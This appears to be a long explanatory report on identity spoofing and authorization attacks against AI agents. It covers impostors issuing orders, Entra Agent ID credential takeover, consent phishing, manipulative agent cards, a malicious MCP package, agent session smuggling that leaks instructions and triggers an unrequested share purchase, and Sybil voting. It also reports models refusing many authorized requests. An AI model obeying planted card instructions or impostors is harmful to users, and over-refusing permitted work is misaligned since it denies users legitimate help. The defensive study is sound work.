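| Verified labels for authors and a list of permissions | 49% | 63% | 86% |
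| The same, plus code that blocks every unauthorized action | 63% | 63% | 100% |

The 5.8% in the first row is chance, since the models saw the same input twice and passed only when they happened to answer it differently. Trustworthy information about authority made a large difference to security but hardly changed how often the models completed authorized requests. With full information, four models, including Kimi K2.6, declined at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 erred the other way, declining just 32% of unauthorized requests.

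Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, without referring to any information about who was authorized. Some of the other failures happened because the test cut models off after five turns. Even so, an owner whose agent refuses a third of legitimate orders may be tempted to loosen its safeguards.

The last row of the table assumes a perfect blocker. Code can come close when it checks whether a user has a permission, because it only has to consult a list. Blocking instructions that come from a document is harder, because the code has to track which text led the model to act.

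*SudoBench* leaves out attacks on the identity check itself, so its labels are always true. It could not have exposed ServiceNow's flaw, in which the system itself authenticated the impostor. Siu and colleagues did test false labels and permissions placed inside documents, after telling the models to ignore such text. The models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed them, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions.

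### Models that write their own identity test

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) falsely told five models that the user had helped develop them. All five said they could not verify this. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and answered them in detail using public information and general engineering knowledge.

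Claude refused to set a test whose answers it could not check. ChatGPT set one but maintained that it measured knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 graded the answers and declared the user "Verified", and Llama 3.2 also accepted the user's claim to be a developer. Unlike a bank that asks for a mother's maiden name, these models had no correct answer on file, so they were judging only whether the answers sounded like a developer's.

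The new status gave no user any extra powers. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether it changed what the user could do, and both answered no. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Llama later refused actual requests for passwords and server details. The study is small, with one scripted conversation per model, and Llama 3.2 is much older than the other models.

Abbas and Xu describe a danger that arises if an application saves the verdict about who a user is. OpenClaw agents write their own memory files, so an agent that recorded "this user is my developer" could treat a stranger as trusted in every later conversation. Unlike Ash's correct suspicion, a mistaken verdict stored in memory would carry over to a new channel. Abbas and Xu therefore want to let only an outside authentication system change an agent's record of who somebody is.

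In an office, an attacker is more likely to be a caller who falsely claims that a manager has approved something. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) tests support agents with such a caller, who wants to change the email address on an account, and with a genuine customer who completes the checks and asks for a refund. Tests need both cases because an agent that refuses everyone would pass a test that included only impostors.

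### T9 and STRIDE

Both cases fit OWASP's T9, identity spoofing and impersonation. Both attackers forged an identity, since neither held the victim's credentials. A team that applied OWASP's decision path literally might still miss the Ash case, because Ash relied on a display name instead of authentication in the private channel.

Shapira and colleagues link Ash's case to prompt injection and system prompt leakage in OWASP's separate list for language model applications. T9 seems a better fit, because the person posing as Chris openly gave orders that the real Chris could have given, rather than hiding instructions in a document. Filtering out suspicious text would have been the wrong remedy, since the text was ordinary and only the sender was false.

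Under STRIDE, both attacks begin with spoofing and then spread to other classes:

| STRIDE class | Ash | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A display name passes for the owner | An email address passes for an employee |
| Tampering | The impostor changes the agent's instructions | The agent creates a false account |
| Repudiation | Orders appear under Chris's name | Actions take place under the employee's identity |
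| Information disclosure | Not part of the attack | An administrator account opens confidential records |
| Denial of service | Ash loses its memory and agrees to shut down | Possible with an administrator's rights |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains administrative access | An outsider becomes an administrator |

ServiceNow's label for the flaw describes the last row of the table. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, the public record of the vulnerability, gives its weakness type as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That describes the powerful example agent well, but the attacker first had to get past a check that accepted an email address without proof of identity. A team that worked from the label alone would reduce the agent's privileges but could leave that check unchanged.

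## Agent accounts that attackers take over or get approved

Ash and the ServiceNow platform took orders from unauthorized people. An attacker who controls an agent's account doesn't need to give the agent orders, because other services will accept the attacker as the agent. The attacker can take over an existing account or persuade somebody to approve a new one. Researchers have demonstrated both against Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents accounts.

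Entra is Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts and logins. At the start of May, Microsoft (2026) described Entra Agent ID as "moving to general availability", and HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* dates the release to May 1. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part study by the monitoring software vendor Datadog, notes that Microsoft's tools for building agents, Copilot Studio and Foundry, already rely on Agent ID.

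### The four parts of an agent's account

Suppose Dana's company sets up its invoice assistants through Entra. The accounts have four parts, each of which depends on the one before:

- The blueprint is the template for one kind of agent. It records the publisher and the permissions the agents need, and it holds the credentials.
- The blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one tenant, which is an organisation's separate area in Entra. It creates the agents there, and the tenant's logs record this work under its name.
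- The agent identity is the account of a single agent, such as the assistant in Dana's department. It can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent.
- The agent user is an optional second account for an agent that needs something only user accounts can have, such as a mailbox. Each agent identity can have one.

An agent identity also has a unique ID and a display name. Microsoft explains that the display name can change. Software that recognised agents by name would therefore repeat Ash's mistake.

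### One credential for many agents

An agent identity has no password, key or certificate of its own. When the assistant needs to call a service, its software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent it will act as. Entra returns an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for one in the agent's name. Microsoft says the blueprint is "authorized to impersonate" the agent identity, using "impersonate" in the OAuth sense of acting as another identity with permission. If the assistant is working for Dana, the final token can name her as the subject and the assistant as the actor, which is delegation.

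Microsoft's documentation is not entirely consistent about whether each agent has its own credentials. Its page on blueprints says that each one does, but Compass Security, a security company that tested the system in 2026, could not add credentials to either an agent identity or a blueprint principal.

In Entra's older system for applications, an attacker could take over an application's local account by adding a credential to it. Datadog points out that the new design, which keeps credentials in one place, closes this route. It also lets an administrator block all of a blueprint's agents from logging in during an emergency by disabling the blueprint.

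But anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as every agent created from it. The attacker can make a new key, whereas OWASP's scenario of persistent identity takeover requires finding an existing token. The old key keeps working, so the agents run normally and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

For example, suppose Dana's company publishes a blueprint that its subsidiary also uses. The company runs three agents and the subsidiary runs two. One agent in each tenant has a mailbox, and therefore an agent user. A single new credential on the blueprint opens all of these accounts:

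| Account | Dana's company | Subsidiary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint principals | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent identities | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent users | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All accounts | 5 | 4 | 9 |

An ordinary Entra application used by both organisations would have two accounts, one in each tenant. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, so one credential could give access to up to 500 identities across the two tenants, each with its own permissions.

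Entra issues tokens to an agent identity only for that identity's own tenant, so an intruder cannot use a token copied at the subsidiary to enter Dana's company. But someone who holds the blueprint's credential can request a separate token in each tenant.

### From a parent company to its subsidiary

Datadog demonstrated the problem with two test tenants representing a parent company and a subsidiary. The parent had published a blueprint for human resources agents but had no such agents in its own tenant. The subsidiary had used the blueprint to create an agent to issue temporary passes to employees who had lost access to their accounts. These passes replace both the password and multi-factor authentication.

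The simulated attacker started with a parent company account that had permission to manage agents. Adding a credential to the blueprint let the attacker act as the subsidiary's agent. The agent could issue a pass for any account, including one with the Global Administrator role, which has the widest powers in Entra. The attacker therefore gained control of the subsidiary's whole tenant without first stealing a password or token from it.

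Two design decisions made this possible. The subsidiary relied on a blueprint whose credentials it could not see or manage, and it gave an agent meant for ordinary employees the power to let people into administrators' accounts. If the agent had lacked that power, the attacker could still have entered employees' accounts but would not have taken over the entire tenant so easily.

The only formal link between the two tenants was an administrator's consent to the blueprint, so a software vendor and its customer could be in the same position. Datadog compares the risk to Midnight Blizzard, an incident in which a compromised application in one tenant led to elevated privileges in another. Datadog's demonstration starts after the attacker has captured a powerful account, so it is good evidence of how far the damage can spread, but not of how often attackers reach that point.

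In OWASP's scheme, the case belongs under both identity spoofing (T9) and privilege compromise (T3). The countermeasures for both include requiring a second approval for high-risk changes to authentication. This requirement would have stopped the attack if it had covered new blueprint credentials and the attacker had controlled only one account. The tokens in the demonstration expired after about an hour, but that did not help, because the attacker could obtain new ones with the added credential, which was valid for almost fifteen months.

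Datadog recommends that companies restrict who can change blueprint credentials, watch the logs for new ones, and replace secrets, which resemble passwords, with certificates or federated credentials. These measures protect the blueprint's publisher. Customers can detect less, because their login records show an outside blueprint's secret only after somebody has used it, so an attacker's spare credential could go unnoticed for months.

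Datadog therefore suggests that customers ask whether they can create their own copy of an outside blueprint, so that they control its credentials. This works well when the customer also runs the agent. If the vendor runs it, the vendor still needs a way to log in, and an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems may be able to log in the same way.

### The roles and permissions Microsoft blocks

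Microsoft limits what attackers can do with an agent they take over. According to Microsoft, agent identities cannot hold the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role. An agent user has no password, and Microsoft restricts interactive logins to it, so an attacker cannot simply sign in as they could with an employee's account.

Entra also blocks some of the permissions that let software read or change an organisation's data. When Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services, Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many permissions are harmless, but Compass Security considered six of the allowed ones dangerous. For example, Entra blocks one permission that allows broad changes to applications but allows a similar one that is enough to add credentials to them.

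In another of Compass Security's demonstrations, an attacker who had taken over a blueprint owner's account added a credential, acted as one of the blueprint's agents, and used the agent's right to assign roles to make the owner a Global Administrator. Entra would have blocked the agent from receiving that role, but it allowed the agent to assign it to a person. Datadog's simulated attacker got around the same block by using an agent to enter an administrator's account. Microsoft's restrictions would be effective only if they also covered permissions that lead to a forbidden role.

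Compass Security also ran about 460 tests of who could make sensitive changes to agents' accounts, and 60 of the attempts succeeded. Blueprint owners and two administrator roles, Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator, could make every change tested on a blueprint. Administrators of ordinary applications could not control agents' accounts, and sponsors could only add other sponsors. Separating sponsors from owners is sensible, because the person accountable for an agent doesn't need the power to impersonate it.

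The research took roughly two weeks and did not consider Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules for allowing or refusing a login based on its circumstances. Microsoft has also kept changing the system. In July, Datadog found a notice in Microsoft's documentation that all risk detections for agents were offline. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced previews of Conditional Access templates for agents and of just-in-time privileges, which an agent holds only while it needs them. Just-in-time privileges would have helped in Datadog's scenario if a person had to approve each use, but an attacker acting as the agent could activate any privileges that the agent could activate by itself.

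### Agents that act with their maker's rights

People can sometimes misuse an account without taking it over. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents built in Copilot Studio that log in to other services as the employee who made them. Shamir works for the security company SpecterOps, and the post advertises the company's software for tracing such connections.

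Suppose a finance director builds an agent to answer budget questions and lets all employees use it. A trainee asks about salaries. The agent opens the salary file with the director's rights, and the file service has no indication that a trainee asked. Each access decision seems reasonable on its own, since the director needs the file and the trainee is allowed to use the agent. If the director also makes the agent public, a stranger can ask the same question without logging in.

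Shamir warns that editing rights can be even more powerful. A colleague who helps maintain the agent can change its instructions while it still uses the director's credentials.

This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The agent should request the file with the trainee's rights, or the company should limit the agent's users to people who may see everything it can open. Shamir does not say how common the problem is, but it depends on an option that Microsoft documents and now lets administrators restrict.

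### CoPhish

An attacker who cannot take over an approved agent may be able to get a false one approved, usually through consent phishing. Consent phishing sends people to the real login page, rather than the fake one used in ordinary phishing, and asks them to grant an application access to their data.

Suppose Dana receives a link to a new "invoice helper". It leads to a genuine Microsoft page, where she logs in and confirms on her phone. Microsoft then asks whether the helper may read her mail, and she agrees. Microsoft has identified Dana correctly and she has given her consent, but the helper's stated purpose is false, because it was built to copy her mail for an attacker. Microsoft's login system cannot detect this, since it can check which permissions the helper requests but not what its operator will do with them.

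Multi-factor authentication does not prevent this, because Dana completes every step herself. Passkeys, which are login keys that work only on the genuine site, do not prevent it either, because she is on the genuine site. Changing her password afterwards may not help if the company leaves the helper's approval in place.

Datadog described a version of this attack called CoPhish in October 2025. The attacker builds a chatbot in Copilot Studio and uses its built-in "Login" button to send people to a consent request. If they agree, the chatbot can forward their access token to the attacker. SlashID, another security vendor, explains that the lure comes from a genuine Microsoft domain and that the forwarding happens on the server, so the victim's computer may show nothing unusual. The attacker can then access whatever the victim approved. This may include the inbox, calendar and notes, according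 to Expert Insights' *Warning As New Attack Uses Copilot Studio Agents For OAuth Phishing*.

The chatbot makes the request for approval more convincing, but this kind of theft is older than AI agents. Datadog recommends strict rules on which applications employees may approve, along with monitoring for suspicious changes in Copilot Studio. The rules address the cause more directly, because if an employee cannot approve an unknown application, it matters less whether the chatbot fools them. They offer less protection when the request targets an administrator who can approve it.

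CoPhish fits OWASP's T15, human manipulation, if the victim agrees because they trust the chatbot. It also fits T9, since the attacker acts under a false identity.

### BluePhishing

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (November 2026) applies consent phishing to Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. The security company argues that the system closely resembles Microsoft's older model for applications, so it can be abused in many of the same ways. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's genuine consent screen. An administrator who agrees can grant permissions for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can grant only access they already have.

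CoPhish gives the attacker a token for one person's data, while BluePhishing also lets the attacker create accounts inside the victim's organisation. Consent creates a blueprint principal there, and Entra automatically gives it the right to create up to 250 agent identities. The attacker holds the blueprint's credential, so they can act as any of these identities. Entra correctly authenticates the identities because they are valid accounts, and the attacker has not stolen a password.

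Proofpoint has demonstrated the technique only in an experiment. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, reports no evidence of its use in real attacks and says that Proofpoint warned Microsoft before publishing the details. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also says that researchers "demonstrate" it. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access*, presents the technique as already used by criminals, which this evidence does not support.

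Compass Security demonstrated consent phishing with a false agent earlier in the year, before the attack got its name. In its test, the new agent inherited a permission that let it add credentials to the victim's existing applications, so an attacker could have moved from the false agent to genuine software that the company already trusted.

Entra makes the false agents harder to investigate because permissions inherited from the blueprint do not appear on the agent identity itself. A reviewer who checks only the new agent could conclude that it has almost no access. Compass Security found that reviewers have to examine both the blueprint's settings and the permissions granted to its principal.

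The other is the sponsor, whom Microsoft expects companies to contact after a security incident. Compass Security's simulated attacker needed only the account name of somebody in the victim's organisation to fill in this field. An attacker could therefore name Dana as the sponsor of an agent she has never heard of, and the company's record would be complete but name the wrong person as accountable.

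Proofpoint recommends restricting consent to outside blueprints, checking the permissions they request and watching the logs for new agents. Restricting consent would prevent the attack if the few people who can still approve a blueprint check its origin independently, for instance by contacting the supposed supplier at a known address. Log monitoring works only after the approval, but it could limit the damage, since a sudden batch of new agents is easy to notice. CISA and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents, which would also limit the damage if the company compared it with Entra's list often enough.

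The automatic right to create agents is harder to remove. Proofpoint found that an administrator cannot revoke it separately from the blueprint principal. A company can still delete the principal, which is how Microsoft says to remove a blueprint from a tenant.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, reported that Microsoft planned to let any user create a blueprint from early November unless an administrator switched the option off. Redmond welcomed the administrator control but called it "absolutely not OK" to leave the option on by default. Antipov connects the change with BluePhishing and says it could give attackers more opportunities. The change makes little difference to the attack Proofpoint demonstrated, because that attacker creates the blueprint in a tenant they already control. The greater risk is probably inside the company. If ordinary employees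 own more blueprints, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts is more likely to find a blueprint they can add a credential to.

### The Binance theft

The attacks on Entra Agent ID were demonstrations, but hackers did steal from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. They took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

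The interviews are the clearest use of false identity in the case. In a sham interview, someone poses as an employer or an applicant to win the other person's trust. Controls on agents' accounts cannot detect this because the deception is between people.

The tool belonged to Binance, so an attacker who controlled it did not need to introduce a false agent. "Hijacking" could mean that the attacker stole or added a credential, as in a blueprint takeover, or misled the tool through prompt injection. Tighter credential control would help only in the first case.

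In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, an exchange could have prepared for most of the attack with safeguards that predate AI agents, such as checking recruiters and applicants through independent channels. It would also have needed to assume that an intruder might control its AI tool, and to require approval outside the tool for any action that could help move customers' money.

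## False agents and false tools in systems where agents talk to each other

A company's own agent will sometimes choose an attacker's agent for a job after reading a description that the attacker wrote, so the attacker does not always have to capture an agent's account or get a new one approved. Dana's assistant already knows where to find the finance agent, because both belong to her company. But suppose it needs an outside agent to check the credit of a new supplier abroad.

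### How an agent finds and chooses another

The assistant first needs an agent card from each candidate. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to get one. The assistant can check a standard location on a provider's web domain, search a curated registry, or use a card that the company's staff configured in advance. The last is the safest because a person has picked the provider, but it can't find new providers.

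The assistant's software then gives the text of the cards to its language model, which picks a candidate. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the model chooses based on the skills listed on the card, and that the sample requests there are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Finally, the software sends the supplier's details to the address on the chosen card.

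MCP tools work in much the same way. Whoever runs an MCP server writes the names and descriptions of its tools, and the agent's model reads them when deciding which tool to call.

The A2A specification provides for several identity checks along this route, though few of them are compulsory:

| Stage | Rule in A2A 1.0 | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Live systems must encrypt it; the caller should check the other side's certificate | The assistant has reached the domain it meant to reach | Whether it chose the right domain |
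| Card signature | Providers may sign; callers should verify a signature before trusting a card | Nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it | Whether the key's holder is honest |
| Registry | Optional, with no standard design | The registry's operator admitted the agent | What the operator checked |
| Caller's login | The remote agent must enforce the login methods it declares, but need not declare any | The caller holds a valid credential | Who is steering the caller |
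| Claimed skills | None | Nothing | Whether the agent can do the work, and will do it honestly |

The last row matters most for the credit check. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines skills as "largely a descriptive concept", and no step in the protocol tests them.

MCP also leaves most decisions about trust to the people who build and run agents. Its November 2025 specification made authorization optional. Applications had to get the user's consent before calling a tool, and were supposed to distrust descriptions of what a tool does unless they came from a trusted server, but the specification did not define which servers to trust.

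### What a signature on a card proves

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". But Ghumare's guide, published on the foundation's own site, states that signing "fixes card integrity" but "does not fix identity".

To verify a signature, the assistant needs the signer's public key, and the signature itself may include a web address for that key. A card signed with an attacker's own key will therefore pass unless the assistant already knows which key belongs to the real credit agency. The specification permits callers to keep a list of trusted keys but does not require it.

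Signatures still help detect altered cards. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, points out that somebody who swaps or alters a card can redirect calls to another machine or remove the login requirement. If an intruder breaks into the credit agency's web server and edits its card, the old signature no longer matches, and the intruder cannot make a new one as long as the agency keeps its signing key somewhere else. The assistant has to check the signature to notice the change. In AG2's software, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately.

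### Cards that oversell an agent

For *We Have All the Cards* (2026), Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales searched 36.1 million web domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled every card independently, settled their ten disagreements, and judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, contained ordinary marketing text with a line in the middle saying that for questions about such agents "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A person would take this for advertising, but a language model choosing an agent might treat it as an instruction.

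The labels cover only the cards' wording. Nobody tested whether the 310 agents had the skills listed on their cards, so the study can't show how many of those listings were false.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten ways to manipulate an agent's card. Some directly influence which agent is chosen, through hidden instructions or unsupported performance figures. Others misrepresent what the agent does, as when a weather assistant also offers cryptocurrency transactions, or when two skills look harmless separately but are dangerous together. The rest help a manipulated card pass inspection, for example with look-alike characters or missing fields.

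Missing fields in an agent's card are a poor warning sign of a false agent at the moment, because honest providers leave them out too. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found cards from 65 organisations in its catalogue, but only ten had published one that a client following the specification could read. An assistant that rejected every faulty card would therefore turn away most of these organisations. *The A2A Standard* attributes the errors to the lack of a validator or registry that would alert publishers to them.

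In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of an agent's card affects whether models choose that agent. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 flight-booking requests and a set of agent cards that included a duplicate of the ticketing agent's card with altered text. When the duplicate repeated the same description three times, adding no new information, the models chose it in 89.6% of cases. When one description was positive and the other negative, they chose the positive one about 98% of the time. Avoiding an agent with a negative description is sensible, but the models also chose the more positive card 84% of the time when the two descriptions were similar in tone.

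Both models are old and were tested only on booking flights, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The underlying weakness is more likely to apply, because a model that can compare only the providers' own descriptions must choose by them. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) describes the same problem in systems where one agent plans the work and assigns it to others. Manipulated descriptions can make the planner give one agent far too many tasks, or make another agent look unreliable so that the planner avoids it.

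### Screening cards before use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SECCARD, a system that screens each card before the choosing agent reads it. SECCARD checks that the required fields are present, applies fixed rules to detect problems such as disguised characters, and then uses a separate language model to judge the card. That model has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can only cause a wrong verdict.

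Inserting each of the ten manipulations into 60 harmless real cards produced 600 bad ones. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, caught 97% of these and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Among the cards from the web, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false.

Results varied widely by judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 bad cards but flagged almost half of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised two false alarms and missed five bad cards. On a separate set of 260 invented cards, GPT-5.5 caught 92.3% and the small open model Mistral Nemo caught 25.8%. The study did not test attackers who keep revising a card until it passes, which would be easy for anyone who can run the same judge.

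Screening can only find claims that look suspicious, so it misses plausible lies. If a provider writes "checks company credit in 40 countries" but covers only three, nothing on the card looks odd. Dana's company could test the agent by asking about several suppliers whose finances it already knows. That would expose an incompetent agent, but a dishonest one could answer the test questions correctly and misbehave later.

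### The package that posed as Postmark

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. Someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages, and developers installed it so that their agents could send mail through Postmark. The server worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to September 17, 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

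Koi, a security company that sells software for screening such packages, discovered the change. Koi said the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not previously published its MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

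The amount of stolen mail is much less certain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% represented active users and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Both download figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads happened within about a week, which does not fit Koi's description of a tool that developers had long relied on. Neither figure measures how many people ran the altered version.

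The false part of the tool's identity was its connection with Postmark. Koi reports that the developer used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects, so confirming who he was would have reassured a cautious buyer. Verifying his signature would not have exposed the malicious version, since he could have signed it himself. Authentication between the tool and Postmark would have succeeded, because the tool sent mail through the customer's own account.

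A smarter agent would probably have missed the theft too, because the package's code added the hidden recipient after the agent handed over the message, and the agent learned only that the message had been sent. Asking the user to approve each email would also have failed, because the user would have seen only the intended recipients.

Two simple controls would have worked. The first was to check Postmark's documentation, which did not mention the package. The second was to stay on a reviewed version and compare each update with the previous one before installing it, which would have shown a single added line. Removing the package from npm did not help existing users, because their installed copies kept forwarding mail until deleted.

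OWASP lists supply chain compromise as T17, which leads to suitable remedies such as checking where software comes from. T9 also fits, since its longer description covers impersonating outside services. But a team that looked only under T9 might strengthen the agent's login, which this attacker did not need to get past.

### A remote agent that misuses the conversation

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The user's agent contacts the remote agent it intended to contact, but that remote agent is malicious. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages while they work on a task, and the malicious agent can use the extra messages to give instructions of its own. The user normally sees only the final answer.

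In both demonstrations, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that Unit 42 had built to misbehave. In the first, the research agent asked a series of apparently harmless follow-up questions. The assistant's replies gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. In the second, the research agent added "processing requirements", and the assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The user received a normal news summary each time.

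Unit 42 published these two staged cases on October 31, 2025, without a success rate, and had not seen the technique in a real attack at that time. But the cases show that a conversation about news can lead to a purchase. Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A, because the attack relies on one agent trusting another and could work over any protocol that supports a continuing conversation.

Unit 42 recommends signed cards, among other measures, but acknowledges that they do not stop a trusted agent from being subverted. Its best defence is to have the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the language model cannot influence. This would have stopped the share purchase, but it would have stopped the leak only if the company also treated answering a question as a sensitive action. Few users would put up with confirming every reply.

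It also proposes comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the conversation if a message strays from that request. If the user asked for news, a demand to buy shares is easy to recognise as a departure, but a question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to judge, because an honest research agent might ask the same thing in order to select relevant stories.

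A more reliable approach would be to limit what the assistant can access during the conversation. The company could run the exchange in a separate process that receives only the news request and has no access to the portfolio or the trading tool. The research agent would then obtain nothing valuable, whatever it asked.

Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* puts this attack in the same category as agents that act under another identity. This is misleading because the research agent used its own identity throughout. Pillar Security recommends rejecting mismatched identity claims, which would not have helped here because the agent made none. It also recommends tokens with a narrow scope, which could have helped if the assistant's token for the news task did not permit trades.

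### Mutual authentication and registries

An A2A card can declare any of five ways for a caller to prove its identity, including API keys, OAuth and mutual TLS. A piece of software called certified adds mutual TLS to A2A. With it, the remote agent checks the caller's certificate against a list of known clients before accepting any message, so a stolen token alone is not enough to connect.

Mutual TLS suits Dana's assistant and the finance agent, because the company can give both certificates and enter each on the other's list. It is less useful with a credit-check agent that the assistant found this morning. The assistant can confirm that it has reached the domain on the agent's card, but a fraudster who registers a convincing domain can get a valid certificate for it. Mutual TLS also would not have stopped the attacks in Unit 42's demonstrations, because the assistant and the hostile research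 agent were both using their real identities.

A registry can supply the missing introduction if its operator knows the providers. How much a listing proves depends on what the operator required, such as a working email address, control of a domain, company documents or a test of the agent's skills. A stranger was able to publish a tool under Postmark's name on npm, which is also a registry. Requiring publishers to prove control of the Postmark domain would have kept that package out, but it would not have stopped a dishonest employee with access to the domain from publishing the same code.

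Companies can't yet assume that different registries apply the same rules. Ghumare notes that A2A still has no standard registry, so a company with many agents has to build or buy its own. Approvals also go out of date, because providers can change a card or the software behind it after the operator has inspected both. The operator would need to repeat the inspection after every change, and would still miss software changes that don't alter the card.

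### Why a vote does not settle it

If the assistant can't judge a single agent, it might ask several and follow the majority. Voting works well against honest mistakes. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

A Sybil attack removes that independence because one party controls many of the voters. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* assumes that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. Suppose ten honest agents examine a fraudulent supplier and all vote to reject it. An attacker with eleven identities can outvote them, and requiring a two-thirds majority for approval raises that number only to twenty. In general, *h* + 1 false agents can outvote *h* unanimous honest ones under simple majority rule, so adding honest voters helps only if they cost less than the attacker's copies.

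Asking a random sample doesn't solve the problem either. The table shows what happens if a registry lists 100 honest agents and the assistant picks five agents at random:

| Attacker's identities | Share of the registry | Chance that the attacker controls at least three of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 80% | 94% |

Signed cards and mutual authentication don't change these numbers, because every identity has its own valid key. Proofpoint showed that a single approved blueprint in Microsoft's Entra can create up to 250 agent identities, enough to outvote 249 honest agents in any system that gives each identity a vote.

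Huang recommends reputation systems against Sybil attacks, but a simple one is also vulnerable to them, because the attacker's agents can rate one another highly. Reputation is harder to fake if it comes only from customers who have paid for real work, or if new agents have to wait before their ratings count.

The more direct remedy is to count owners instead of agents. If each verified company gets one vote, the attacker with 400 agents also gets only one, and has to set up another company for each additional vote. This makes the attack more expensive but not impossible, and it requires a registry of who owns each agent. The votes also aren't guaranteed to be independent, since five companies whose agents run on the same language model may all be misled by the same forged annual report.

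## Websites that cannot tell agents, bots and people apart

Websites also have to work out whether an unfamiliar visitor is a person, an agent acting for a person, or a bot, meaning a simpler program that repeats one task, such as copying pages or trying passwords. When Dana's assistant opens a supplier's site for the first time, the site has no record of it and usually doesn't ask it to log in.

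Sites can mistake a bot for an agent or an agent for a person. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example of each, using data from Cequence, which sells bot defences.

### A false agent and a disguised one

During one week in October 2026, attackers made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a popular consumer agent. They were credential stuffing, which means trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, and every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The attackers made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week, so counting visits by name would have greatly overstated the agent's popularity.

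The attackers forged the agent's name and tried to enter customers' accounts with stolen passwords. STRIDE classifies both as spoofing, but they need different remedies. Multi-factor authentication could protect the customers even if the site still misidentified the visitor as an agent.

The second case involved a genuine agent. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, completed multi-factor authentication, read bills, checked what old phones were worth and put new ones in shopping carts. It presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

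A browser update exposed the suspicious traffic. Browsers normally send sites their version number, and the carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version. At a steady pace, about a seventh of them would have had it after two days. In the suspicious traffic, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Thousands of separate people are unlikely to update at nearly the same time, but a company that runs many browsers on its own servers can update them all at once.

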